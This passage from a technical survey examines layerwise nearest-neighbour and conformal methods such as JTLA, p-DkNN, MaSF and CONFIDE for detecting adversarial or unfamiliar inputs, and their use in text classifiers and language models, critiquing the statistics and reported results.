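| Foreign score instead of adversarial score | 0.708 | 0.749 |
| Last layer only | 0.635 | 0.740 |

Using every layer helped considerably on SVHN and slightly on CIFAR-10, which supports the idea that early layers contain useful evidence. Pairs of layers added nothing, perhaps because combining single layers already captures most disagreements.

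Fisher's method did slightly better than the harmonic mean despite its false assumption. Average precision depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so a method's score does not drop if its p-values are too small for all inputs.

Another version of JTLA treats the statistics from all layers as one vector, instead of combining separate test results, and measures how far this vector is from those of ordinary inputs. This version did worse than Fisher's method in the tests above, but better against the researchers' own adaptive attack on MNIST. The Fisher version lost much of its accuracy as the attack's changes to the images grew larger, while the vector version beat all the other detectors. The attack was designed against the Fisher version, so the vector version might lose this advantage if an attack targeted it instead. On SVHN, Odds had higher average precision than both versions against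 the adaptive attack.

The adaptive attack was probably not the hardest possible test, because it targets neighbour counts pooled over all layers, and JTLA was designed to use more than these counts. An attacker could instead try to raise the layerwise p-values directly, so that no layer looks unusual.

### p-DkNN: evidence before acceptance

In a DkNN or JTLA, a small p-value is a reason to reject an input. In p-DkNN, the method of Dziedzic and colleagues, it is a reason to accept one. p-DkNN starts from the assumption that an input is equally close to all classes and abstains unless the distances to its neighbours disprove this. The full method has six steps:

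1. At each layer, find the k nearest examples in a validation set, and record their distances and labels.
2. Use Welch's analysis of variance to test whether the average distance is the same for every class among the neighbours. This version of the test allows the classes to have different spreads.
3. If the averages differ significantly, compare every pair of classes with a t-test. Each test gives a p-value for the claim that the input is closer to one class than to the other, and an effect size, which is the difference in average distance divided by the standard deviation.
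4. Correct the p-values for the number of tests, and take the doubled average across layers and then across rival classes.
5. If the smallest resulting p-value is below the chosen significance level, predict the class with the largest effect size. Otherwise, abstain.
6. Abstain as well if the input is too far from the convex hull of the predicted class.

The convex hull of a class is the smallest region without dents that contains all its examples. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In spaces with many dimensions, nearly every new example lies outside its class's hull, so the result depends mainly on how far outside the user allows it to be.

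The doubled average has the opposite effect here to its effect on the attacked input. p-DkNN accepts an input only if the p-values are small, so a single inconclusive layer can make it abstain. Suppose the last of four layers gives a p-value near 0, but the first three cannot separate the classes and each give 0.5. The doubled average is 0.75, so p-DkNN abstains. Disagreement between layers therefore counts against accepting the input, as intended.

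But early layers often fail to separate the classes even for ordinary inputs, which helps explain why the strict version can reject 10% of clean MNIST digits. To loosen the test, Dziedzic and colleagues gave the last layer most of the weight, from 70% on FashionMNIST and GTSRB to 94% on MNIST. With the MNIST weights, the input above would have a combined p-value of about 0.03. This weighting makes p-DkNN more practical, but on MNIST it also makes the method close to a test of the last layer alone.

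### Do the t-tests apply to nearest neighbours?

A t-test compares the means of two groups of independent measurements, and is most reliable when the measurements are roughly normally distributed or the groups are large. The distances in p-DkNN are the k smallest out of thousands, in ascending order. Sorting them is not a problem, because it does not change their mean. If the validation examples are independent draws, the distances below the k-th are also independent of one another, given the k-th.

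Selecting only the nearest neighbours causes a more serious problem, because it cuts off the distances for every class at the same radius. If the examples of each class are spread evenly around an input in d dimensions, the neighbours within a radius r have an average distance of rd/(d + 1), regardless of how densely the class is packed. In ten dimensions, 60 neighbours from class A and 15 from class B would both average about 0.91r. The t-test would show no difference between the classes, although a DkNN would count four times as many votes for A. The test can detect that B's examples begin farther away than A's, but it doesn't measure how many neighbours each class has.

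The introduction of the p-DkNN paper instead describes selecting the k closest neighbours in each class. The distances would then reflect how densely each class is packed, but classes with more examples would tend to look closer than rare ones.

There may also be nothing to test at a late layer, where all the neighbours of an ordinary input often have the same label, leaving no second class to compare. Dziedzic and colleagues fill such gaps with p-values of 0 or 1. They also tried a variant that stops considering a class once it is missing from a layer's neighbours. This variant gave a p-value of exactly 0 to 99.6% of ordinary digits, but also to 56% of the letters in NotMNIST.

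The version used for the main image results is simpler than the six steps. It searches the training set instead of a validation set, and omits the analysis of variance, the correction for multiple tests and the convex hull. It also multiplies the p-values by their weights and then averages them again over the layers, which violates Vovk and Wang's rule. With four layers, this makes the result about a quarter of what it should be.

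To accept the desired share of ordinary images, p-DkNN needed a threshold of 0.0019 on MNIST and 0.15 on SVHN. This suggests that its p-values do not mean the same thing on every dataset, so they are better understood as scores than as error probabilities.

JTLA's multinomial model is also inaccurate, since a carelessly written 4 has a different mixture of neighbours from a neat one. This matters less because JTLA ranks its statistic among those of real examples instead of comparing it with a theoretical distribution. A poor model can make JTLA miss anomalies, but does not by itself invalidate the p-values of single layers.

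### Where p-DkNN improves on the DkNN

In the tests on foreign images described earlier, p-DkNN accepted fewer of the images than the DkNN in six of eight cases, though in three of those the difference was only one or two percentage points. It did worse than the DkNN in the other two, both on SVHN. It also accepted more of the rotated images on FashionMNIST and SVHN.

The improvement looks largest against the feature-matching attack. The table compares the share of attacked images that each method accepted with the share it both accepted and misclassified.

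| Dataset | Accepted, DkNN | Accepted, p-DkNN | Accepted and wrong, DkNN | Accepted and wrong, p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| FashionMNIST | 72% | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| SVHN | 69% | 57% | 43% | 40% |
| GTSRB | 52% | 45% | 46% | 39% |

On MNIST, p-DkNN accepted far fewer attacked images than the DkNN but made slightly more errors. The DkNN had correctly classified most of the extra images that p-DkNN rejected. This is still an improvement for a user who wants to be warned of any attack, but p-DkNN was clearly better at avoiding wrong answers only on GTSRB.

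Dziedzic and colleagues also compared p-DkNN with an earlier version of JTLA. On foreign images, the two did about equally well on MNIST, p-DkNN did better on SVHN, and JTLA did slightly better on CIFAR-10. Against PGD, p-DkNN was the best method on MNIST and SVHN and tied with JTLA on CIFAR-10. In these tests, p-DkNN used all its steps except the convex hull and took its neighbours from the training set.

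### Layerwise tests without neighbours

MaSF, a method by Haroush and colleagues, replaces the neighbour search with much simpler statistics. It takes the largest value in each filter's grid of activations and computes a p-value for how unusual that value is for the class. It combines the p-values within each layer using Simes's method, which takes the smallest value of m·p₍ᵢ₎/i, where m is the number of p-values and p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest. It then combines the resulting p-values across layers with Fisher's method.

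The order of the two methods matters. Simes's method works well when a few p-values are very small, and Fisher's when many are moderately small. At a false alarm rate of 5%, MaSF detected an average of 96.4% of foreign images over 18 tests. Swapping the methods, so that Fisher's was used within layers and Simes's across them, reduced this to 90.1%. This suggests that a foreign image stands out in only a few of a layer's filters, but does so in many layers.

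MaSF calibrates its final score on examples that the network did not see in training, so its guarantee holds despite the dependence between layers. Haroush and colleagues used training examples instead when they compared MaSF with other detectors. Calibrating this way breaks the guarantee, but they report similar results with the valid procedure. Dependence may still have reduced MaSF's accuracy. It did slightly worse than a competing detector in several tests on DenseNet, a network in which layers pass their outputs to many later layers. Haroush and colleagues suggest that these connections make the layers' statistics more correlated and Fisher's score noisier.

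Magesh and colleagues instead chose a rule that is valid under any dependence. They sort K conformal p-values and flag the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

Here α is the largest acceptable false alarm rate. The sum in C allows for dependence, and ε adds a margin so that the guarantee holds with high probability for the actual calibration set. Both corrections lower the p-value needed to raise an alarm, so the method needs more calibration data. With 11 scores, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0015 to raise an alarm by itself. The smallest p-value that 750 calibration examples can produce is only just below that. Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 examples.

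One method combined Mahalanobis distances and feature correlations from several layers with a score based on the logits. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the combination caught 97% to 98% of images from four other datasets at a false alarm rate of 10%, while the best single type of score caught 92% to 96%. The fourth layer was the most useful for detecting house numbers, but other layers were better for the remaining three datasets, so relying on any single layer would have been risky. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applies a similar procedure to language models, with several hallucination scores in place of layers.

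More recent detectors often keep the comparison between layers but drop the p-values. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of each class at every layer and compares the resulting map with the typical map for the predicted class. This directly tests for the change of class between early and late layers that motivated the DkNN. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also looks for inconsistencies between layers and calibrates its detector using only ordinary inputs.

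*AdvScan* (2026) detects adversarial examples from the power a device consumes while running the network. It computes a p-value for each layer but does not combine them. Deeper layers consistently gave lower p-values for attacked inputs, so the final detector uses only the last layer. Its alarm threshold is 0.00001, but ranking an input among the 100 ordinary values in its reference distribution cannot give a p-value that small. The threshold therefore presumably relies on the values following a normal distribution.

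## Nearest-neighbour support in text classifiers

Nearest-neighbour search can classify text about as accurately as softmax if each layer represents a sentence as a fixed-length vector. Researchers have used neighbours mainly to explain predictions and find faults in datasets. They have done much less to test whether weak support from neighbours identifies adversarial or unfamiliar text.

### One vector per sentence

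A text classifier first replaces each word with a vector of numbers, called a word embedding. The next layers often output one vector per word, so longer sentences produce more vectors. A DkNN cannot directly compare the outputs for sentences of different lengths, because cosine similarity and Euclidean distance need vectors of equal length.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Eric Wallace, Shi Feng and Jordan Boyd-Graber represented each sentence as a single vector in two ways. Their recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a vector, the hidden state, after each one. They used the final hidden state to represent the whole sentence. Their convolutional network slides filters over three, four or five adjacent words at a time. For each filter, they kept only the highest activation in the sentence, a step called max pooling. If a filter gives 0.1, 0.8 and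 0.3 at three positions, the sentence's vector contains 0.8 but not the position it came from.

With k = 75, the DkNN finds 375 neighbours for each sentence across five layers of the recurrent network, or 300 across four layers of the convolutional one. Wallace and colleagues replaced the approximate hashing used in 2018 with a k-d tree, which finds the exact nearest neighbours by repeatedly splitting the stored vectors along one coordinate. They accepted a slower search to get more accurate explanations.

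SNLI, one of the six tasks, has two sentences per input. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The network encodes the sentences separately as vectors u and v, then joins u, v, their elementwise product and their absolute difference into one vector. The DkNN looks for neighbours only in the two layers after this step, so on SNLI it cannot compare early layers with late ones.

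The DkNN's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of softmax in every test.

| Task | Recurrent, softmax | Recurrent, DkNN | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST) | 86.7% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Customer reviews, positive or negative | 82.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Topics of questions (TREC) | 91.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
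| Polarity of opinions (MPQA) | 88.9% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 81.2% | 81.0% | | |

### Conformity is an uncalibrated share

Wallace and colleagues measure support by conformity, the share of neighbours over all layers that carry the predicted label. With N*(x) supporting neighbours, l layers and k neighbours per layer,

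conformity(x) = N*(x) / (lk).

In the small DkNN, 9 of the attacked input's 15 neighbours were supporting, giving it a conformity of 0.60, but its credibility was only 0.10. Conformity does not use a calibration set, so the conformal limit on false alarms does not apply to it.

According to the paper's description of the method, the stored labels are the network's own predictions for the training examples, while Papernot and McDaniel used the original labels. The two sets of labels are mostly the same if the network fits its training data well.

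Wallace and colleagues also calibrated the score as in the 2018 paper, but found that this did not improve their explanations. This is not surprising, because calibration turns the neighbour count into a rank. It can change the size of a drop in support, but it cannot reverse the order of two drops from the same starting point.

### Removing one word at a time

They used conformity to estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction. The method, called leave-one-out, deletes a word and measures how far the support for the original prediction falls:

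importance(wᵢ) = conformity(x) − conformity(x without wᵢ)

Suppose that 270 of a positive review's 300 neighbours are positive, and that deleting "charismatic" leaves only 180. The word's importance is 0.90 − 0.60, or 0.30. If deleting "is" leaves 267 positive neighbours, its importance is 0.01. A negative value means the prediction has more support without the word. Explaining a 20-word sentence takes 21 runs of the network, each followed by a neighbour search at every layer.

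Wallace and colleagues compared conformity with two other measures of word importance on the SST film reviews. One deletes words in the same way but measures the drop in softmax confidence. The other uses the gradient to approximate the effect of deleting a word. They divided each word's importance by the total for its sentence and highlighted words whose share was above 0.05. The average sentence had 20.23 words. On average, conformity highlighted 3.65 of them, softmax confidence 5.79 and the gradient 5.32.

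A shorter list is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Conformity changes in steps of one neighbour, so deleting a minor word often leaves it unchanged, whereas softmax confidence usually changes at least slightly.

A second test checked whether the methods account for context. "Terribly" is usually a negative word, but not in "terribly charismatic". Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews containing "great", replaced that word with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front of it. They then used each method to rank the words in the 66 resulting sentences from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with the gradient, 1.68 with softmax confidence and 7.9 with conformity. The first two methods nearly always treated it as the most negative word.

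The test measures agreement with a human reader, not which words influenced the network. If softmax confidence rises when "terribly" is deleted, the word was lowering it, however unreasonable that may be. Conformity explains the DkNN's vote, so explanations based on neighbours could give someone who uses the ordinary softmax classifier too favourable a picture of it.

### Annotation artifacts and redundant sentences

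SNLI is a useful test case because its shortcuts are known. The people who wrote its hypotheses often used negations or words such as "sleeping" for contradictions, and general words such as "outside" for entailments. A network can therefore guess many labels from the hypothesis alone. Wallace and colleagues took five such words per label from earlier research and measured where each method ranked them among the words of a sentence, with 1 as the most important. The table shows the average rank of the five words.

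| Label | Examples | Average rank, conformity | Average rank, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Neutral | tall, favorite | 1.73 | 3.37 |
| Contradiction | sleeping, no | 1.70 | 3.29 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than softmax confidence did. The exception was "nobody", which both methods always ranked first. In one case, the premise described a man in a blue shirt and the hypothesis described him in a black one. The network wrongly predicted entailment, and conformity gave high importance to "wearing" rather than to the colour.

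These rankings suggest that neighbour support could help a researcher find shortcuts in a dataset. They are weaker evidence about what the softmax classifier relies on, since nobody knows how much it uses each word. A stronger test would plant an artificial cue in the training data and check which method detects it.

The method fails on redundant sentences. If a review praises a film with four positive words, deleting any one leaves the other three, and the neighbours stay positive. None of the four then gets much importance, although together they determine the prediction. Deleting words in pairs would catch some of these cases, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs to test.

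The neighbours were also less helpful than in image classification. Wallace and colleagues did not find training examples that made sense to people as explanations on either SST or SNLI.

### Robustness inferred from images

Wallace and colleagues describe conformity as a better measure of uncertainty for noisy and adversarial inputs, but they rely on Papernot and McDaniel's image results and did not test adversarial or foreign text. Later attacks on the neighbour vote weakened the evidence from images. That evidence may also not apply to text, because an image attack can begin with tiny pixel changes that the layers then magnify, whereas replacing a word swaps one whole embedding for another, so the change may already be substantial in the early layers.

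### Neighbours in transformers

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, networks in which each layer updates every word's vector using the vectors of the other words. Their input starts with a special marker, and a classifier can use the marker's last-layer vector as a summary of the text. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, searched for neighbours of this vector. They also tried averaging or max pooling over all words, and some other layers, but the marker's last-layer vector worked best.

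Their neighbours do not have equal votes. If dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbour i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T),

where a smaller T gives the closest neighbours more influence. With T = 1 and squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, the weights are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Squared distances of 101, 102 and 104 give exactly the same weights, because only the differences matter. The vote therefore cannot reveal that a text is far from all the training data, even though it uses distance.

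Rajani and colleagues let the neighbours decide only when softmax confidence was below a threshold, which they chose on validation data. This leaves errors with high softmax confidence uncorrected, whereas a DkNN checks every prediction. They tested the combination on four entailment datasets:

- A small sample of SNLI.
- The same sample with added examples that people had minimally edited to change the label.
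- ANLI, for which people wrote examples that fooled a network.
- HANS, which contains sentences designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on word overlap.

| Dataset | BERT | BERT with neighbours | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sample | 75.7% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI with edited examples | 70.5% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| ANLI | 47.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 47.9% |
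| HANS | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

The half-point gain on the edited examples is ten of 2,000 test items. The gain for RoBERTa on ANLI is larger, at about 112 of 3,200, but accuracy remained below 50% on a three-label task. Rajani and colleagues conclude that neighbours make the networks more robust to adversarial inputs. ANLI gives this only limited support, because the people who wrote its examples were trying to fool a network, not a neighbour search.

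Neighbours were more useful for finding mislabelled examples. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a training set of 1,666 examples. For each validation example, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training example, and flagged that training example if the two differed. This flagged 73% of the wrong labels, and 84% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. By these figures, someone would have to check about 145 examples to find about 122 errors. A simpler method, checking the examples with the highest training loss first, would mean checking about 65% of the training set, or nearly 1,100 examples, for a similar result.

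The lists of neighbours also exposed shortcuts. BERT wrongly labelled one sentence pair about a man in a white and orange shirt as a contradiction, and its nearest training examples were contradictions that mentioned colours. A separate method for measuring word importance confirmed that BERT was using the colours. Training on the edited examples removed this error but taught BERT to associate "not" with contradiction, and its accuracy on entailments containing a negation fell by 10%.

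One experiment tested whether BERT depends on such neighbours. Removing the 10% of training examples that the search retrieved most often and retraining BERT reduced its accuracy by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for random examples. The frequently retrieved examples are evidently valuable for training. However, the experiment removed the same examples for all predictions, so it does not establish that a particular prediction depends on its own neighbours.

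### A network trained for the neighbour vote

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, kept the conformal credibility score but changed how the network learns. A DkNN adds neighbour search after training. Their classifier replaces softmax with a weighted vote among the training examples from the start, and training adjusts the representations to make that vote accurate. It uses only the final representation h, and gives each training example i the weight

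wᵢ = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²).

The probability of a label is its share of the total weight. The nonconformity score instead uses the negative of the unnormalised sum of that label's weights. A small case with one training example of each class shows why this difference matters.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.018 | 0.977 |
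| Far away | 3 | 4 | 0.00012 | 0.0000001 | 0.999 |

The distant input has the higher probability, but almost no weight supports either label. Its credibility will be low if ordinary calibration examples have weights like the first input's. A DkNN that searched this layer with k = 1 would give both inputs perfect support for A.

Four of the paper's nine datasets contain text. The last column below gives the share of predictions that stay the same if only the ten nearest training examples vote.

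| Dataset | Labels | Softmax accuracy | Weighted vote | Same label from ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 2 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 99% |
| Stack Overflow question titles | 20 | 86.9% | 86.6% | 85% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 90.5% | 90.4% | 98% |
| Amazon beauty reviews | 5 | 74.0% | 73.8% | 90% |

A short list of neighbours is therefore a fairly faithful explanation on most of these tasks, but for Stack Overflow it would give a different label about one time in seven. Some of the Stack Overflow explanations are easy to follow. A question about menus in Drupal, a system for building websites, had close neighbours that also mentioned Drupal. A question about saving data from an editable part of a web page had no close neighbours, and one of the nearest was about Matlab, a program for numerical computing. A user would know from the low weights not to trust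 that prediction.

Card and colleagues tested credibility on unfamiliar images and tabular data, but not on foreign text. The clearest result came from a dataset of seven forest types, one of which they left out of training. On that type, credibility averaged 0.9 when they calculated it from softmax probabilities and 0.2 when they used the weights. They also used the calibration set to decide when to stop training, which weakens the formal guarantee in the same way as tuning k on that set. In their check on clothing images, however, the error rate stayed close to its target.

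### Conformal neighbours in BERT and RoBERTa

The closest recent relative of the DkNN for text is CONFIDE, which Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, built for BERT and RoBERTa. It searches one hidden layer, which the user selects separately for each network and task. Its nonconformity score for an input x and a label j is

α(x, j) = mean distance to the k nearest examples with label j / mean distance to the k nearest with other labels.

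CONFIDE extends Shafer and Vovk's distance ratio from one neighbour to k. It stores only training examples that the network classified correctly, but does not filter the calibration set. It includes the new input when computing conformal p-values, and reports credibility and conformal confidence as the DkNN does. It can also calibrate each class separately.

In one example from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, the layer did not separate the two answers well. The distances to both classes were between 0.16 and 0.17, so their ratio was close to 1, and credibility was only 0.379.

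CONFIDE improved accuracy mainly in small networks. BERT-tiny has 2 layers and RoBERTa-base has 12.

| Task | BERT-tiny | With CONFIDE | RoBERTa-base | With CONFIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 81.2% | 85.7% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Question and answer pairs (QNLI) | 79.0% | 81.6% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 70.1% | 73.0% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 83.0% | 83.7% | 93.2% | 93.5% |

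These are the most accurate settings from a search over layers and values of k, so the smallest gains may be due to the selection. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, CONFIDE scored 43.0%, far below the 74.7% that RoBERTa-base scored alone.

The improvement on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatically acceptable sentences, is misleading. BERT-tiny's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.0%, but about 69% of the evaluation sentences are acceptable, so labelling every sentence acceptable would do about as well. When the permitted error rate exceeded 25%, the prediction sets for unacceptable sentences never contained the right label.

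Vellore and Jha found similar problems on BoolQ, where CONFIDE with BERT-tiny answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false". Average credibility was 0.576 for those 1,237 questions and 0.645 for questions whose answer was "true", so credibility was little help in spotting the errors. Calibrating each class separately helped but did not restore coverage to the intended level.

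They attribute these failures to broken exchangeability, particularly in datasets with unequal class sizes. But unequal class sizes alone do not break exchangeability. They can explain poor coverage for a rare class when all classes share one calibration list, but not coverage that is too low overall, as on CoLA, or that remains too low after calibrating each class separately. Calibration examples that differ from the test examples, or tuning on the calibration set, are more plausible causes.

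Vellore and Jha often found that an early or intermediate layer worked best, whereas Rajani and colleagues preferred the last. Neither study compared its single layer with a full DkNN vote, so they do not show whether searching every layer would help. Vellore and Jha also tried joining all the word vectors into one long vector instead of using the marker. This gave slightly better results in the two cases they report, but some of the larger experiments ran out of memory.

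### Language models that generate text

A generative language model produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) describes the kNN-LM, a 2020 method that adds neighbour search to this process. The kNN-LM stores a hidden vector for every position in a collection of text, together with the token that came next. For a new context, it retrieves the nearest stored vectors and mixes the probabilities of their next tokens with the model's own. Unlike the DkNN, it uses one layer, has no calibration step, and is meant to improve prediction.

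*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) also measures support from training examples, but more strictly than the DkNN. A small trained network first condenses the main network's representation. The method then counts training examples from nearest to farthest, stopping at the first one that the main network misclassified or whose label differs from the prediction. If the prediction is A and the five nearest neighbours are all correctly classified, with labels A, A, B, A and A in that order, the count is 2, whereas the DkNN would count 4. A single close neighbour that stops the count can therefore remove most of the support.

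Other methods use conformal calibration without neighbours. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) sample 10 to 50 answers to each question and measure how much the question raises the probability of each answer at every layer. If the probability of a one-token answer at some layer is 0.4 with the question and 0.01 without it, that layer contributes ln(0.4/0.01), or about 3.7. They add up the contributions from all layers and rescale the totals so that the sampled answer with the highest total gets 1 and the one with the lowest gets 0. They then average this score with the answer's frequency among the samples.

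Wang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. On average, 11.9% of their prediction sets lacked a correct answer, compared with 14.4% for an earlier conformal method, and the sets contained 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. They do not claim a guarantee when the subject changes. Their rescaling also hides a possible warning sign, because some answer always gets the top layer score, even if the question barely supports any of them.

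*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* calibrates on prompts that did not lead to hallucinations, so its guarantee limits how often it wrongly flags a sound answer, much as the DkNN's guarantee limits how often it rejects ordinary inputs.

A trained probe, which is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden activations as input, can replace the neighbour search. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains probes to predict, among other things, which answer a model will reach after writing out its reasoning. Conformal calibration determines when a probe is reliable enough to make a prediction, and the probes made one on 37% of test examples on average. Unlike a DkNN, a probe does not need the training examples once fitted, but it cannot show a user which of them support its prediction.
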